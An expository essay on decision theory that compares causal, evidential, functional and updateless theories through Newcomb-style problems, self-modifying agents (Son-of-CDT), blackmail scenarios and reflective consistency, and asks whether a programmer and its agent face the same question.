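# Whether decision theory answers the same question for an agent's programmer and for the agent

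## What do a programmer and an agent each decide?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. On the standard account, the agent lists the acts open to it, calculates each act's expected utility (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities), and takes the act with the highest expected utility. The main theories share this account but disagree about which probabilities to use.

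Some agents have a programmer, meaning whoever fixes the agent's way of deciding before it acts. At design time, the programmer chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation. At run time, the agent meets one situation and chooses one act using the information it has then. The two choices usually match. For example, a good chess program makes the best move it can find in each position, and its programmer would gain nothing from having it do otherwise.

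The best policy for a programmer to choose and the best act for the agent to choose can differ when the agent faces a predictor, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. The best policy may then include an act that looks like a clear loss when the agent has to perform it. Some decision theories recommend following the policy, while others recommend the act that looks best at the time. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these theories are rivals or answer different questions.

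### The transparent Newcomb problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and has otherwise left B empty. The contents will not change after the agent chooses.

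*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem, credited to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, and otherwise leaves it empty. Dollars stand for everything the agent cares about.

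The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box, and she acts on that forecast even when the agent then sees an empty one. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point in a conversation that Rob Bensinger published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). He observes that people used to thinking about single acts can easily conclude that the problem is not well defined, because they miss that the predictor responds to the agent's policy.

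The agent might see either of two things and respond to each in either of two ways, so a programmer has four policies to choose from.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take both | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

An agent gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when box B is empty, so only two policies are worth comparing. The first is to take only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. The predictor predicts this agent correctly 99% of the time, and the agent then collects $1,000,000. In the remaining 1% of cases, it finds box B empty and takes both boxes for $1,000. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The second policy is to take both boxes whatever the agent sees,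 and its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The first policy has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is right slightly more than half the time.

The agent decides at run time, when it can already see the million in box B. It gets $1,001,000 if it takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if it takes only box B. Taking both is better by $1,000, and the agent doesn't need probabilities to work this out.

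Both calculations are correct. Suppose one programmer releases 100 agents that leave the $1,000, another releases 100 that always take both, and the predictor errs once in each group. Of the leavers, 99 get $1,000,000 and one gets nothing. Of the takers, one gets $1,001,000 and 99 get $1,000. Each programmer cares about the total for a whole group, which is $99,000,000 for the leavers and $1,100,000 for the takers. Among the agents that see a million, however, the one taker gets $1,000 more than each of the 99 leavers.

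### What separates the two choosers

The programmer chooses among policies and the agent among acts. A policy is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so two programs with different code can implement the same policy. Demski uses this distinction to argue that an agent can sensibly be said to control its policy, even though it cannot replace its whole algorithm. If he is right, this first difference between programmer and agent is open to argument, because an agent could treat its single act as part of a policy it is choosing.

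They also differ in what they know. The agent can see whether the million is in the box, while the programmer knows only the probability that it will be there, which is 99% or 1% depending on the policy. The programmer can accept that an agent looking at the million would do better to take both boxes, because the expected value of the policy of taking both already includes that outcome, with a weight of 1%.

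The programmer and the agent also choose at different times. The programmer writes the code before the predictor makes her forecast, so the code can influence what she puts in the box. This may not hold if she has already forecast the programmer's own choice. By the time the agent acts, nothing it does can affect the contents.

Finally, the programmer and the agent may want different things. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail can give it pride instead of an unusual decision theory. The agent would then rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay, so refusing is the best act given what it wants. A designer could likewise build an agent that dislikes taking the small box more than it values $1,000. For a world like ours, where he thinks the choice between the boxes practically never arises, Schwarz would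 instead build an agent that cares about what happens to others and would still take both boxes. In the standard version of the problem, the programmer and the agent both want only money, so a difference in goals cannot explain why their calculations disagree.

The opaque version helps separate the other differences. In it, the agent learns nothing about box B before choosing, and because it has only one thing to observe, choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. The remaining difference is timing, since the programmer chooses before the forecast and the agent chooses after it. If the agent's choice under a theory differs from the programmer's even here, timing must be the reason. A difference that appears only when the boxes are transparent is due to the information the agent gains by seeing inside them.

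### Four decision theories

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the most popular theory among academic specialists, an agent chooses the act whose expected causal effects are best. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as the act *a* with the highest value of E(V | do(*a*), *x*), where V is the payoff, *x* is what the agent has observed, and "do" is an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, one sets the act to *a* as if from outside, lets everything causally downstream of the act change accordingly, and holds the rest fixed. Other formalisations of CDT agree on what matters here, which the philosopher Melissa Fusco states as a constraint: if the agent is certain that a state of the world is causally independent of its acts, then supposing that it performs one of them does not change the probability of that state.

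In the opaque problem, let *p* be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually finds box B empty. With transparent boxes, *p* becomes 0 or 1, and the agent still takes both. At design time, however, CDT favours one-boxing in both versions, because choosing a policy before the forecast affects the forecast, and a policy of one-boxing has far better effects. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a follower of CDT who heard about the problem early enough would choose to bind itself to one-boxing.

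Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the traditional rival, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on that act, E(V | *a*, *x*), treating its own act as evidence like any other. In the opaque problem, one-boxing is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing and filled the box. The agent therefore compares 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box, as its programmer would want. They disagree when the boxes are transparent. An agent that already sees the million learns nothing more about the contents from its own act, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. An EDT agent would also commit in advance to leaving the $1,000, so it does worse because it sees the contents before choosing.

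On the standard formulation, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the agent is not already certain that it will two-box. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells developed refinements of EDT that recommend two-boxing even when box B is opaque. Demski adds that an EDT agent that can predict its own act at least as well as the predictor can will learn to two-box, because it knows itself well enough that the act gives it no further evidence about the box.

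The 2017 paper proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Philosophy*. An agent that follows FDT regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and it chooses as if fixing that output wherever the function is computed. The motivating comparison is with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6288 and 1048, neither influences the other, yet one cannot sensibly imagine the first displaying a different sum while the second stays the same. On this view, a good predictor contains a model of the agent's decision function, which is something like the second calculator. So the agent asks what would happen if this function, given this input, returned "one box", and it lets the forecast vary along with the act.

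In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) compares CDT, EDT and FDT by which non-causal correlations they count. CDT counts none, EDT counts all, and FDT counts only correlations with events that would have been different if the agent's algorithm had produced a different output.

In the opaque problem, FDT gives the same figures as EDT, $990,000 against $11,000, and the agent takes one box. In the transparent problem, FDT differs from both older theories. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent vary only its response to seeing the million, and write *q* for the probability that it would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $990,000 + *q* × $10, and taking both is worth $10,010 + *q* × $990. If *q* is 1, these are the programmer's figures of $990,010 and $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000, although it can see the million. When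 it considers taking both boxes, it imagines that the predictor foresaw this, so that it would probably be looking at an empty box instead.

This last step is the hardest to accept, and it lacks a finished theory. A function that returns "one box" on some input does so by mathematical necessity, so the agent must reason about what would be true if a mathematical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula that works once there is a graph of which things depend on the function's output. They have no general method for drawing the graph, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacAskill considers the gap serious enough to call FDT a "promissory note" rather than a theory. For both box problems as stated, where the predictor is known to model the agent well, one can draw the graph by hand.

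Wei Dai (2009) first described *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on the online forum LessWrong. He asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm S that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. He notes that running S doesn't answer the question of what to return, because the question is what S should be. A UDT agent follows the policy that is best according to the probabilities it held before any observation. It uses the observation to look up which part of the policy applies, and it never discards the possibilities that the observation seems to rule out.

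Dai's first version still selected one output at a time, for the input actually received. *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on the theory, recounts that he had assumed the best overall strategy would somehow emerge from these local choices, until he found an apparent counterexample. In the repaired version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a whole strategy first, as McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at any input, the agent computes, for every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the sum of M(*f*, E) × U(E) over all histories E, where U(E) is the utility of a history and M(*f*, E) is how probable that history is if the agent implements *f*. It chooses the mapping with the highest sum, and when it receives X, it returns the output that mapping assigns to X.

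Under UDT1.1, the agent in effect does the programmer's calculation itself. With transparent boxes, it works through the table of four policies, picks the one worth $990,010, and so leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million. With opaque boxes, it takes one box.

FDT and UDT agree on both problems, and people who work on them disagree about how to distinguish the two. In the 2021 exchange, Bensinger describes FDT as an umbrella term for UDT-like theories. Demski prefers to leave open whether an agent that follows FDT updates on its observations. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent compares whole policies in the formalisation they prefer, and that they used single outputs in the paper because the difference does not affect its examples.

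### Two questions, one question, or a word

Everyone in this debate accepts the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the $990,010 gives an agent that is looking at the million any reason to leave the $1,000.

Schwarz thinks that if you can see the million, the rational choice is to take both boxes, because that guarantees you $1,000 more. He says it is standard lore that agents who choose irrationally in problems of this kind mostly end up richer. He grants that one can also ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. But he thinks this question for the programmer is separate from the agent's question about what to choose. Its answer depends on the environment, and a good answer to it does not make leaving the $1,000 rational. MacAskill similarly separates the evaluation of acts from that of dispositions and procedures,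 and complains that FDT's advocates slide between them.

The newest version comes from Schmied (2026). *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes leaving the term "decision theory" to academics and renaming the work of Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how an agent should bind its future self to make choices that are not. An agent that has bound itself leaves the $1,000 to honor its earlier self's commitment, and it needs no strange beliefs about what the box would otherwise contain. Schmied offers this as a way to make FDT's recommendations acceptable to people who find them absurd, though he does not accept it himself. A commenter on his Substack, whom he addresses as Kenny, is more willing to accept it. Kenny thinks that the algorithm it is rational to choose does not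 output the rational act, and that this is no more puzzling than the old conflict between judging acts by their own consequences and judging them by the rules with the best consequences.

Schmied replies to Kenny that the defenders of FDT and UDT make a much stranger claim, that leaving the money is the correct act. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that there is one question and that a good theory must answer it the same way at both times. They argue that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they had advance notice. From this they infer that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. They add that they would expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it in future problems of this type as soon as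 they can.

A commenter on Dai's post states the one-question view most literally: the agent should do what its creator would want. It should imagine that the creator had time to write a giant table listing the best output for every possible input, and then return the entry for the input it received. This leaves the agent no question of its own to answer. Another reader proposed calling it "pass the buck" decision theory.

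Opponents resist the inference that an agent who should bind itself in advance should also act as if bound when it is not. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that an agent may rationally want to commit beforehand to taking one box, and may rationally take both if it failed to commit. They do not see this as a defect in a theory. Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations "insane", but concedes that he cannot prove his point from premises both sides would accept, and thinks his opponents cannot either.

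The two sides in this stalemate may be using a word differently. Schmied quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attributes much of the academics' lack of interest in these theories to a "semantic disagreement" about what the project of decision theory is and what words like "right" mean. The 2017 paper provides some support for this. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the causal decision theorists by saying they would prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of action endorses. Schwarz applies the word to the act the agent is choosing. Two people who use the word in these different ways could agree about what every agent does and earns, and about what every programmer should write, and still contradict each other about who is rational.

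People disagree about how much of the dispute this explains. One reader, commenting on Schmied's essay, objects that the word "rational" is worth arguing over. The reader admits to being confused about what the word means, but takes rationality to be a core part of what one ought to do. The reader does not concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational while a more elegant account of rationality might still be found.

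## What would each theory tell a programmer to build?

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued that designers of AI systems can mostly ignore the dispute between decision theories. He is sympathetic to CDT, but he thought it would not typically be rational to build an agent that takes both boxes, whether CDT, EDT or UDT is correct. On his account, CDT is a claim about which decisions are rational, and building an agent is itself a decision. A programmer who accepts CDT should therefore write the program with the best effects, even if that program later makes choices that are irrational under CDT.

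When the predictor reads the finished program before she fills box B, the program affects her forecast, so all the theories recommend building a one-boxer.

The theories also agree about how to build a program that will meet a copy of itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows CDT defects because it treats its copy's choice as something it cannot influence, so both get 1. But a programmer who writes the code before it is copied can cause both programs to cooperate, so even if he follows CDT, he writes a cooperator and gets 2. Garfinkel also thought that the theories agree about how to build twins.

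This agreement is about what the program should do in a given problem, and it leaves open which theory, if any, the program should follow. The smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to EDT, shows why that matters. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one to refuse to smoke. She would gladly accept the first, which improves her chance of getting a million dollars, and reject the second, which does not lower her risk of cancer. So a programmer who follows CDT wants an agent that takes one box, but he does not want an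 EDT agent. In these two problems, he wants the agent to act like an FDT agent, which takes one box and smokes.

Later in the same discussion, Garfinkel said he was less sure how far the agreement extends. It depends on when the predictor makes her forecast.

### When the predictor has forecast the programmer

Suppose the predictor has studied the programmer but never sees the program. Before he starts work, she puts the million in box B if she expects him to write a one-boxer. Her predictions are right for 99% of programmers. Similarly, a supplier who knows a firm's engineers well might decide on her final offer before they write the software that will respond to it.

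The programmer now chooses after the forecast, so CDT and EDT disagree about which program he should write, just as they disagree about what the agent should do in the ordinary opaque problem. If he follows CDT, he writes a two-boxer, which gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer would, whatever the opaque box holds. The predictor probably forecast this, in which case the opaque box is empty and the program gets only $1,000. If he follows EDT, he treats his choice of program as evidence about the forecast and writes a one-boxer.

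A programmer who follows FDT also writes a one-boxer, provided that the predictor forecast his choice by modelling how he decides. Suppose instead that the predictor relied on a gene that strongly predicts which program a person will write, and that he cannot observe in himself. Under EDT he still writes a one-boxer, because doing so would be good news about the box. Under FDT he treats the gene like the lesion and writes a two-boxer, because the predictor's forecast would have been the same whatever his decision function returned.

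Now suppose the programmer looks inside box B before he writes anything and sees the million there. The predictor based her forecast on what he would write if he saw it. Under CDT he still writes a two-boxer. Under EDT he now writes a two-boxer too, because his choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Under UDT he writes a one-boxer, because he makes the same comparison of policies as in the transparent Newcomb problem.

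| What the predictor forecast from | What the programmer knows about box B | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished program | Nothing | One-boxer | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| The programmer, before he wrote it | Nothing | Two-boxer | One-boxer, if his choice is evidence of her forecast | One-boxer, if her forecast depends on how he decides |
| The programmer, before he wrote it | It holds the million | Two-boxer | Two-boxer | One-boxer, on the same condition |

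CDT departs from the one-boxing answer whenever the forecast comes before the programmer's choice, while EDT departs from it only when he has seen the money. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant classifies theories by three separate questions: whether an agent identifies with its algorithm or with a physical object, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, and whether it updates on what it observes. A version of EDT that did not update would have the programmer write a one-boxer in every row of the table. So EDT and UDT disagree about the programmer who has seen the million because EDT updates, not because it is evidential.

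The programmer can therefore face a Newcomb problem of his own, in which case moving from run time to design time only shifts the dispute from the agent to him. If someone taught the programmer his trade before the predictor began studying him, all the theories agree that she should have taught him to write one-boxers. But a sufficiently well-informed predictor could have forecast the teacher's choice too. The theories agree only if someone makes the design choice before the predictor gathers evidence for the forecast, and without having seen the result.

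None of this refutes Garfinkel's claim, which is only about what "typically" holds. Most programmers have no reason to think anyone has already staked a million dollars on what they will write. The harder cases matter more for agents that can rewrite themselves, because such an agent is its own programmer and may have existed for a long time before it starts rewriting itself.

### Son-of-CDT

Suppose an agent that follows CDT can rewrite itself at noon and expects to meet predictors in the afternoon. It compares the programs it could adopt as it compares any other acts, by the effects each would have from noon onwards.

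Some of the predictors will read the agent's code at one o'clock, after the agent has rewritten it at noon. The rewrite will affect what they read, and therefore what they put in their boxes, so a program that takes one box has much better effects against them. Other predictors read the code at eleven. Nothing the agent does at noon can change what they saw, so it treats the contents of their boxes as settled and calculates that a program that takes both boxes will collect an extra $1,000 from each of them. The program with the best effects overall, called Son-of-CDT, therefore takes one box when the forecast depends causally on the noon rewrite and both boxes when it does not.

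According to CDT, the agent should not install FDT, even though followers of FDT tend to find full boxes. On CDT's calculation, an FDT successor would do no better than Son-of-CDT against the one o'clock predictors and $1,000 worse against the eleven o'clock ones. The agent could see an advantage in FDT only by departing from CDT and reasoning that the eleven o'clock predictors had foreseen which program it would install at noon, so that its choice is linked to what they did.

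Son-of-CDT classes a predictor as early or late by whether the rewrite influenced the information she used, not by when she made her forecast. A predictor might make her forecast at two o'clock from a copy of the code saved at eleven, and Son-of-CDT would treat her as early because the rewrite had no influence on the copy. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference website, describes the program as acting as if it controls whatever is logically correlated with its choices, but only where that lies causally downstream of its creation. Any further agents it builds inherit this dividing moment instead of using the moment of their own creation.

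Soares and Fallenstein describe the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that follows CDT can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play each other at time 4. At time 1 the agent would turn itself into a cooperator, because both copies will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't, neither copy will make the change at time 3, because each regards the other as independent and a cooperator earns less than a defector against any given opponent. But the copies are identical, so if one made the change, the other would too.

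The agent wants the same things at time 1 and time 3, but it attributes different consequences to its choice. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for the combination of an agent's preferences and its method of working out what would happen, and they say that this target drifts under CDT. At any given moment, a CDT agent has reason to stop the drift by fixing its present target permanently. The result is Son-of-CDT, which does well in every problem of this kind that begins after the agent fixes its target, but does as badly as CDT in every problem that began earlier.

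Critics find the dividing moment arbitrary. Suppose two agents have identical goals, but one rewrites itself on Monday and the other on Wednesday, and a predictor copies the code of both on Tuesday. When she later presents them with the same pair of boxes, the first agent takes one box and the second takes both. A defender of CDT can answer that the date matters because the predictor's copy contains the Monday rewrite but not the Wednesday one. This answer will satisfy only people who already think that causal influence should guide a choice.

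In practice, a programmer who follows CDT might leave out the exception for early predictors. If he expects one predictor in a thousand to be early, the exception is worth about a dollar per encounter, and writing and testing it may cost more. Without it, his agent would take one box every time. An early predictor who foresaw this would have filled the box, so the programmer would end up richer for leaving the exception out.

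### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case with much higher stakes by building on a simpler one. An AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher, known to be honest and able to predict the system perfectly from its source code, gets hold of that code. He also has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, it can be stopped only if the system pays him $100 million within a day. He is risk-averse, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay.

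If the system follows CDT, it pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher knows this and releases the virus. If he had found code that refuses to pay, he would have left the system alone. A programmer who follows CDT and foresees the theft would therefore write a system that refuses. So far this is the same as the first row of the table, with a blackmailer reading the finished program.

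In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher already has the system's original code but has not yet decided whether to release the virus. The system learns of the situation and gets a chance to rewrite itself. It could install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. The researcher will not see whether it does. He will use the original code to predict what the system would do with this chance, and he will act on that prediction.

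A system that follows CDT considers two possibilities. If the researcher has concluded that it would install the patch, no virus is coming, and the patch makes no difference. If he has concluded that it would not, the virus is coming, and the patch would raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million. Since the patch never helps and sometimes adds to the loss, the system declines it. The researcher works through the same argument, releases the virus and collects his money.

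If the system is certain that the researcher expects it to do without the patch, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from installing the patch, because $49 million plus the $100 million it pays afterward is still less than $150 million. Yet a system that reliably took the patch would have lost nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein compare this with the reasoning they would like to formalise. The researcher is analysing an instance of the system, and that instance faces the same question and will answer it the same way. If the system takes the patch, so does the instance, and the researcher leaves both alone. FDT and UDT are attempts to make this reasoning precise.

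Offering the system the patch before the theft would not help. The researcher's forecast will still start from the original code, and a follower of CDT treats whatever that code does in the researcher's analysis as independent of its own choice. Having the system choose among whole policies would not help either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that selects policies before updating refuses to pay in the simpler blackmail case but still pays in the retro version. Choosing a policy in advance solves the simpler case because the problem there comes from updating on the sight of the virus. It doesn't solve the retro version because CDT still assumes that two runs of the same code are independent.

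Soares and Fallenstein use the retro blackmail case to answer the practical objection that programmers needn't settle these questions if an intelligent system can find and repair the flaws in its own way of deciding. They reply that a system that starts with CDT will repair only what counts as a flaw by CDT's standard. It will turn itself into Son-of-CDT, which still pays the retro blackmailer, and will then find no more flaws to repair.

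The argument depends on the system being sure that it is not the instance in the researcher's analysis. If he forecasts by running a detailed simulation, the system might wonder whether it is the simulated one. It would then have a causal reason to take the patch, since its choice could persuade him to hold back. Soares and Fallenstein also note that the sum the system would pay to avoid the patch depends on how likely it thinks the simulated copy is to avoid it, and that this can depend on how one draws the causal graph. So the exact price of $49 million is not a firm result, though the refusal to take the patch is firmer as long as the system believes that its choice and the forecast are causally separate.

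### Why EDT also recommends a replacement

An agent that follows EDT has reason to change how it decides when it foresees that information will make it worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that such an agent, if it expected to face transparent boxes, would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead it to take both boxes. EDT may therefore not be the safer theory for an agent that can rewrite its own code, even though the table shows that a programmer who follows EDT still writes a one-boxer after the predictor has made its forecast about him.

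Soares and Fallenstein give another example, Evidential Blackmail. The same rich trading system has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He then sends the system a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this without revealing which is the case.

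A system that follows EDT pays. Given that the message has arrived, paying means that there is no scandal and the loss is $100 million, while refusing means that there is one and the loss is $150 million. A system that follows CDT refuses, because the scandal has either happened or not and paying does nothing to prevent it.

Before any message arrives, a system that would pay has a higher expected loss than one that would refuse. The system that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and pays $100 million. In the other 0.4% of cases, it loses $150 million to the scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A system that would refuse gets the message only when the scandal is real, and it never pays, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Being a refuser does not make a scandal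 more likely. A follower of EDT who thought about this early enough would therefore program itself to refuse, and a programmer who followed EDT would also program the system to refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT is unstable in much the same way as CDT. An EDT agent's replacement would also need a dividing line, but in a different place. When a CDT agent rewrites itself, it disregards whatever it can no longer affect, whereas an EDT agent disregards the possibilities it has already ruled out. This is why the programmer who has seen the million writes a two-boxer. An EDT agent that rewrites itself before the message comes will refuse to pay, but one that waits until the message is on the screen sees no reason to rewrite itself.

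### Does a correct theory have to recommend itself?

A decision theory is *reflectively consistent* if its followers would not choose to replace it with another. CDT lacks this property, and Soares and Fallenstein note that philosophers had already called the theory "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending". The argument against CDT is that choosing how to make decisions is itself a decision, so a decision theory should apply to it. When applied to that choice, CDT fails Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that the correct theory endorse its own use.

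Programmers have a practical reason to care about this, whatever they think of the argument. A system that can rewrite itself will not keep a theory if following it means adopting another. Someone who installs CDT in such a system should expect a Son-of-CDT agent before long, and should study how that agent will behave. This prediction about the software would hold even if CDT were the correct account of rational choice.

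It is harder to defend the claim that this instability makes CDT false. Some causal decision theorists see no defect here, including Joyce and, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, Simon Burgess. On their view, replacing one's decision procedure can be an act with consequences like any other. CDT gives the correct verdict on that act and on the later act of taking both boxes. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts at different times. Ethicists call such a theory self-effacing and do not usually think that this alone refutes it.

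Garfinkel counted the instability as some evidence against CDT, but he gave more weight to the principle that it is not rational to do what will definitely make things worse. A follower of UDT violates this principle by leaving $1,000 in plain sight. Garfinkel admitted that he could support this ranking only by intuition.

An example that Yudkowsky and Soares use for another purpose makes it harder still to require that a theory always recommend itself. They imagine a predictor who rewards exactly the agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If the reward were large enough, a programmer should install this alphabetical rule whether he followed CDT, EDT or FDT, so FDT too recommends its own replacement in some worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such problems unfair because the predictor rewards how an agent decides, not what it does. Excluding them leaves the more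 reasonable requirement that a correct theory recommend itself wherever payoffs depend only on the agent's actual or predicted acts. CDT still fails this requirement, but a defender of CDT can fairly ask why the truth about rational choice should depend on this class of problems and not on a wider or narrower one.

Passing the test does not prove much either. Son-of-CDT passes as soon as it is adopted, since its followers have already fixed the standard by which they would judge any further change, yet hardly anyone proposes it as the true theory of rational choice. Reflective consistency might therefore help eliminate theories, but more than one theory can have it, and a system that starts with one stable theory will not necessarily switch to a better one.

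Schmied instead replies that the gap between Son-of-CDT and FDT hardly matters in practice. He recommends a general commitment to act from now on as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act. Someone who makes this commitment for CDT's reasons has no reason to honour it towards anyone who predicted their behaviour before they made it. But Schmied doubts that such forecasters exist. To make a difference, a predictor would need to have studied the person closely enough, before the commitment, to tell whether they would adopt this policy or FDT itself. The two are so similar that he finds such a forecast hard to imagine, and he thinks the same is true of almost all agents in the universe.

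This seems right for human beings but is less clear for software, because a saved copy of a program contains everything about how it decides. Soares and Fallenstein note that anyone with an agent's original source code can place it in a problem that began in its past. They also suggest that an agent's own programmers might know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. At that accuracy, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem would average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. An agent that starts with CDT and later rewrites itself will remain vulnerable to anyone who kept the earlier version. Its programmer can prevent this by writing the refusal to pay blackmailers into the original code, and all of these theories give him reason to do so unless someone has already predicted what he will do.

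## When does the best policy consist of the best actions?

A programmer can usually get the best policy by telling the agent to do whatever looks best at the time. Two conditions guarantee this, and a predictor can violate either one.

Suppose an agent makes one observation and then performs one act. A policy π assigns an act π(*o*) to each possible observation *o*, and its value at design time is

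V(π) = Σ P(*o* | π) × U(*o*, π),

where the sum runs over all the possible observations. P(*o* | π) is the probability that an agent with this policy observes *o*, and U(*o*, π) is the utility it can then expect.

The chances are *fixed* if P(*o* | π) is the same whatever the policy. The payoffs are *separate* if U(*o*, π) depends only on the act that the policy assigns to *o*, and not on what the agent would have done after some other observation. If the chances are fixed and the payoffs are separate, the value becomes

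V(π) = Σ P(*o*) × U(*o*, π(*o*)).

Each act now affects just one term of the sum. The programmer maximizes the total by maximizing each term, so for each observation he picks the act with the highest expected utility given that observation. The agent makes the same choice at run time. They can disagree only about observations with zero probability, which add nothing to the total.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both avocado and hummus and found evidence that she prefers hummus. He suggests that a theory that judges by her original probabilities would have her choose avocado. Demski replied that a policy can have her choose one sandwich if she discovers she prefers avocado and another if she discovers she prefers hummus. Suppose she originally thought there was a 70% chance that she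 preferred avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Always choosing avocado is worth 0.7, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1. So even her original probabilities favour choosing hummus if she discovers she prefers it.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the payoff after each observation depends only on the action taken there, but the chance of each observation depends on the policy. An agent that sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But a policy of taking both lowers the chance of seeing the million from 0.99 to 0.01.

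A predictor can also break the separation of payoffs while leaving the chances fixed. A MIRI employee gave an example in the comments on MacAskill's post. A predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, staking her $2 against its $1. If the agent wins, she pays only if she predicts that it would have paid after losing. The agent has a 50% chance of losing under any policy. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Yet once the agent has lost, paying costs it $1 and brings it no benefit.

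What an agent would do in one problem can even affect its payoff in another. In Newcomb's Revenge, a case from Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a demon puts $1 million in an opaque box only if she has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose the agent is equally likely to meet either problem, and neither predictor makes mistakes. The agent should take both boxes from the demon whatever it would do in the ordinary problem. Its average payoff is then $500,500 if it would take one box in the ordinary problem and $501,000 if it would take both. The best policy is therefore to take both boxes in the ordinary problem too, although one-boxing there would be better if the agent were sure never to meet the demon.

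The opaque Newcomb problem satisfies both conditions, because the agent has only one thing to observe. An EDT agent therefore does what its programmer wants, but a CDT agent does not. The CDT agent holds the contents of the box fixed when it compares acts, whereas U in the formula lets them vary with the policy. So the guarantee also assumes that the agent and the programmer calculate expected utility in the same way.

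### Decision trees

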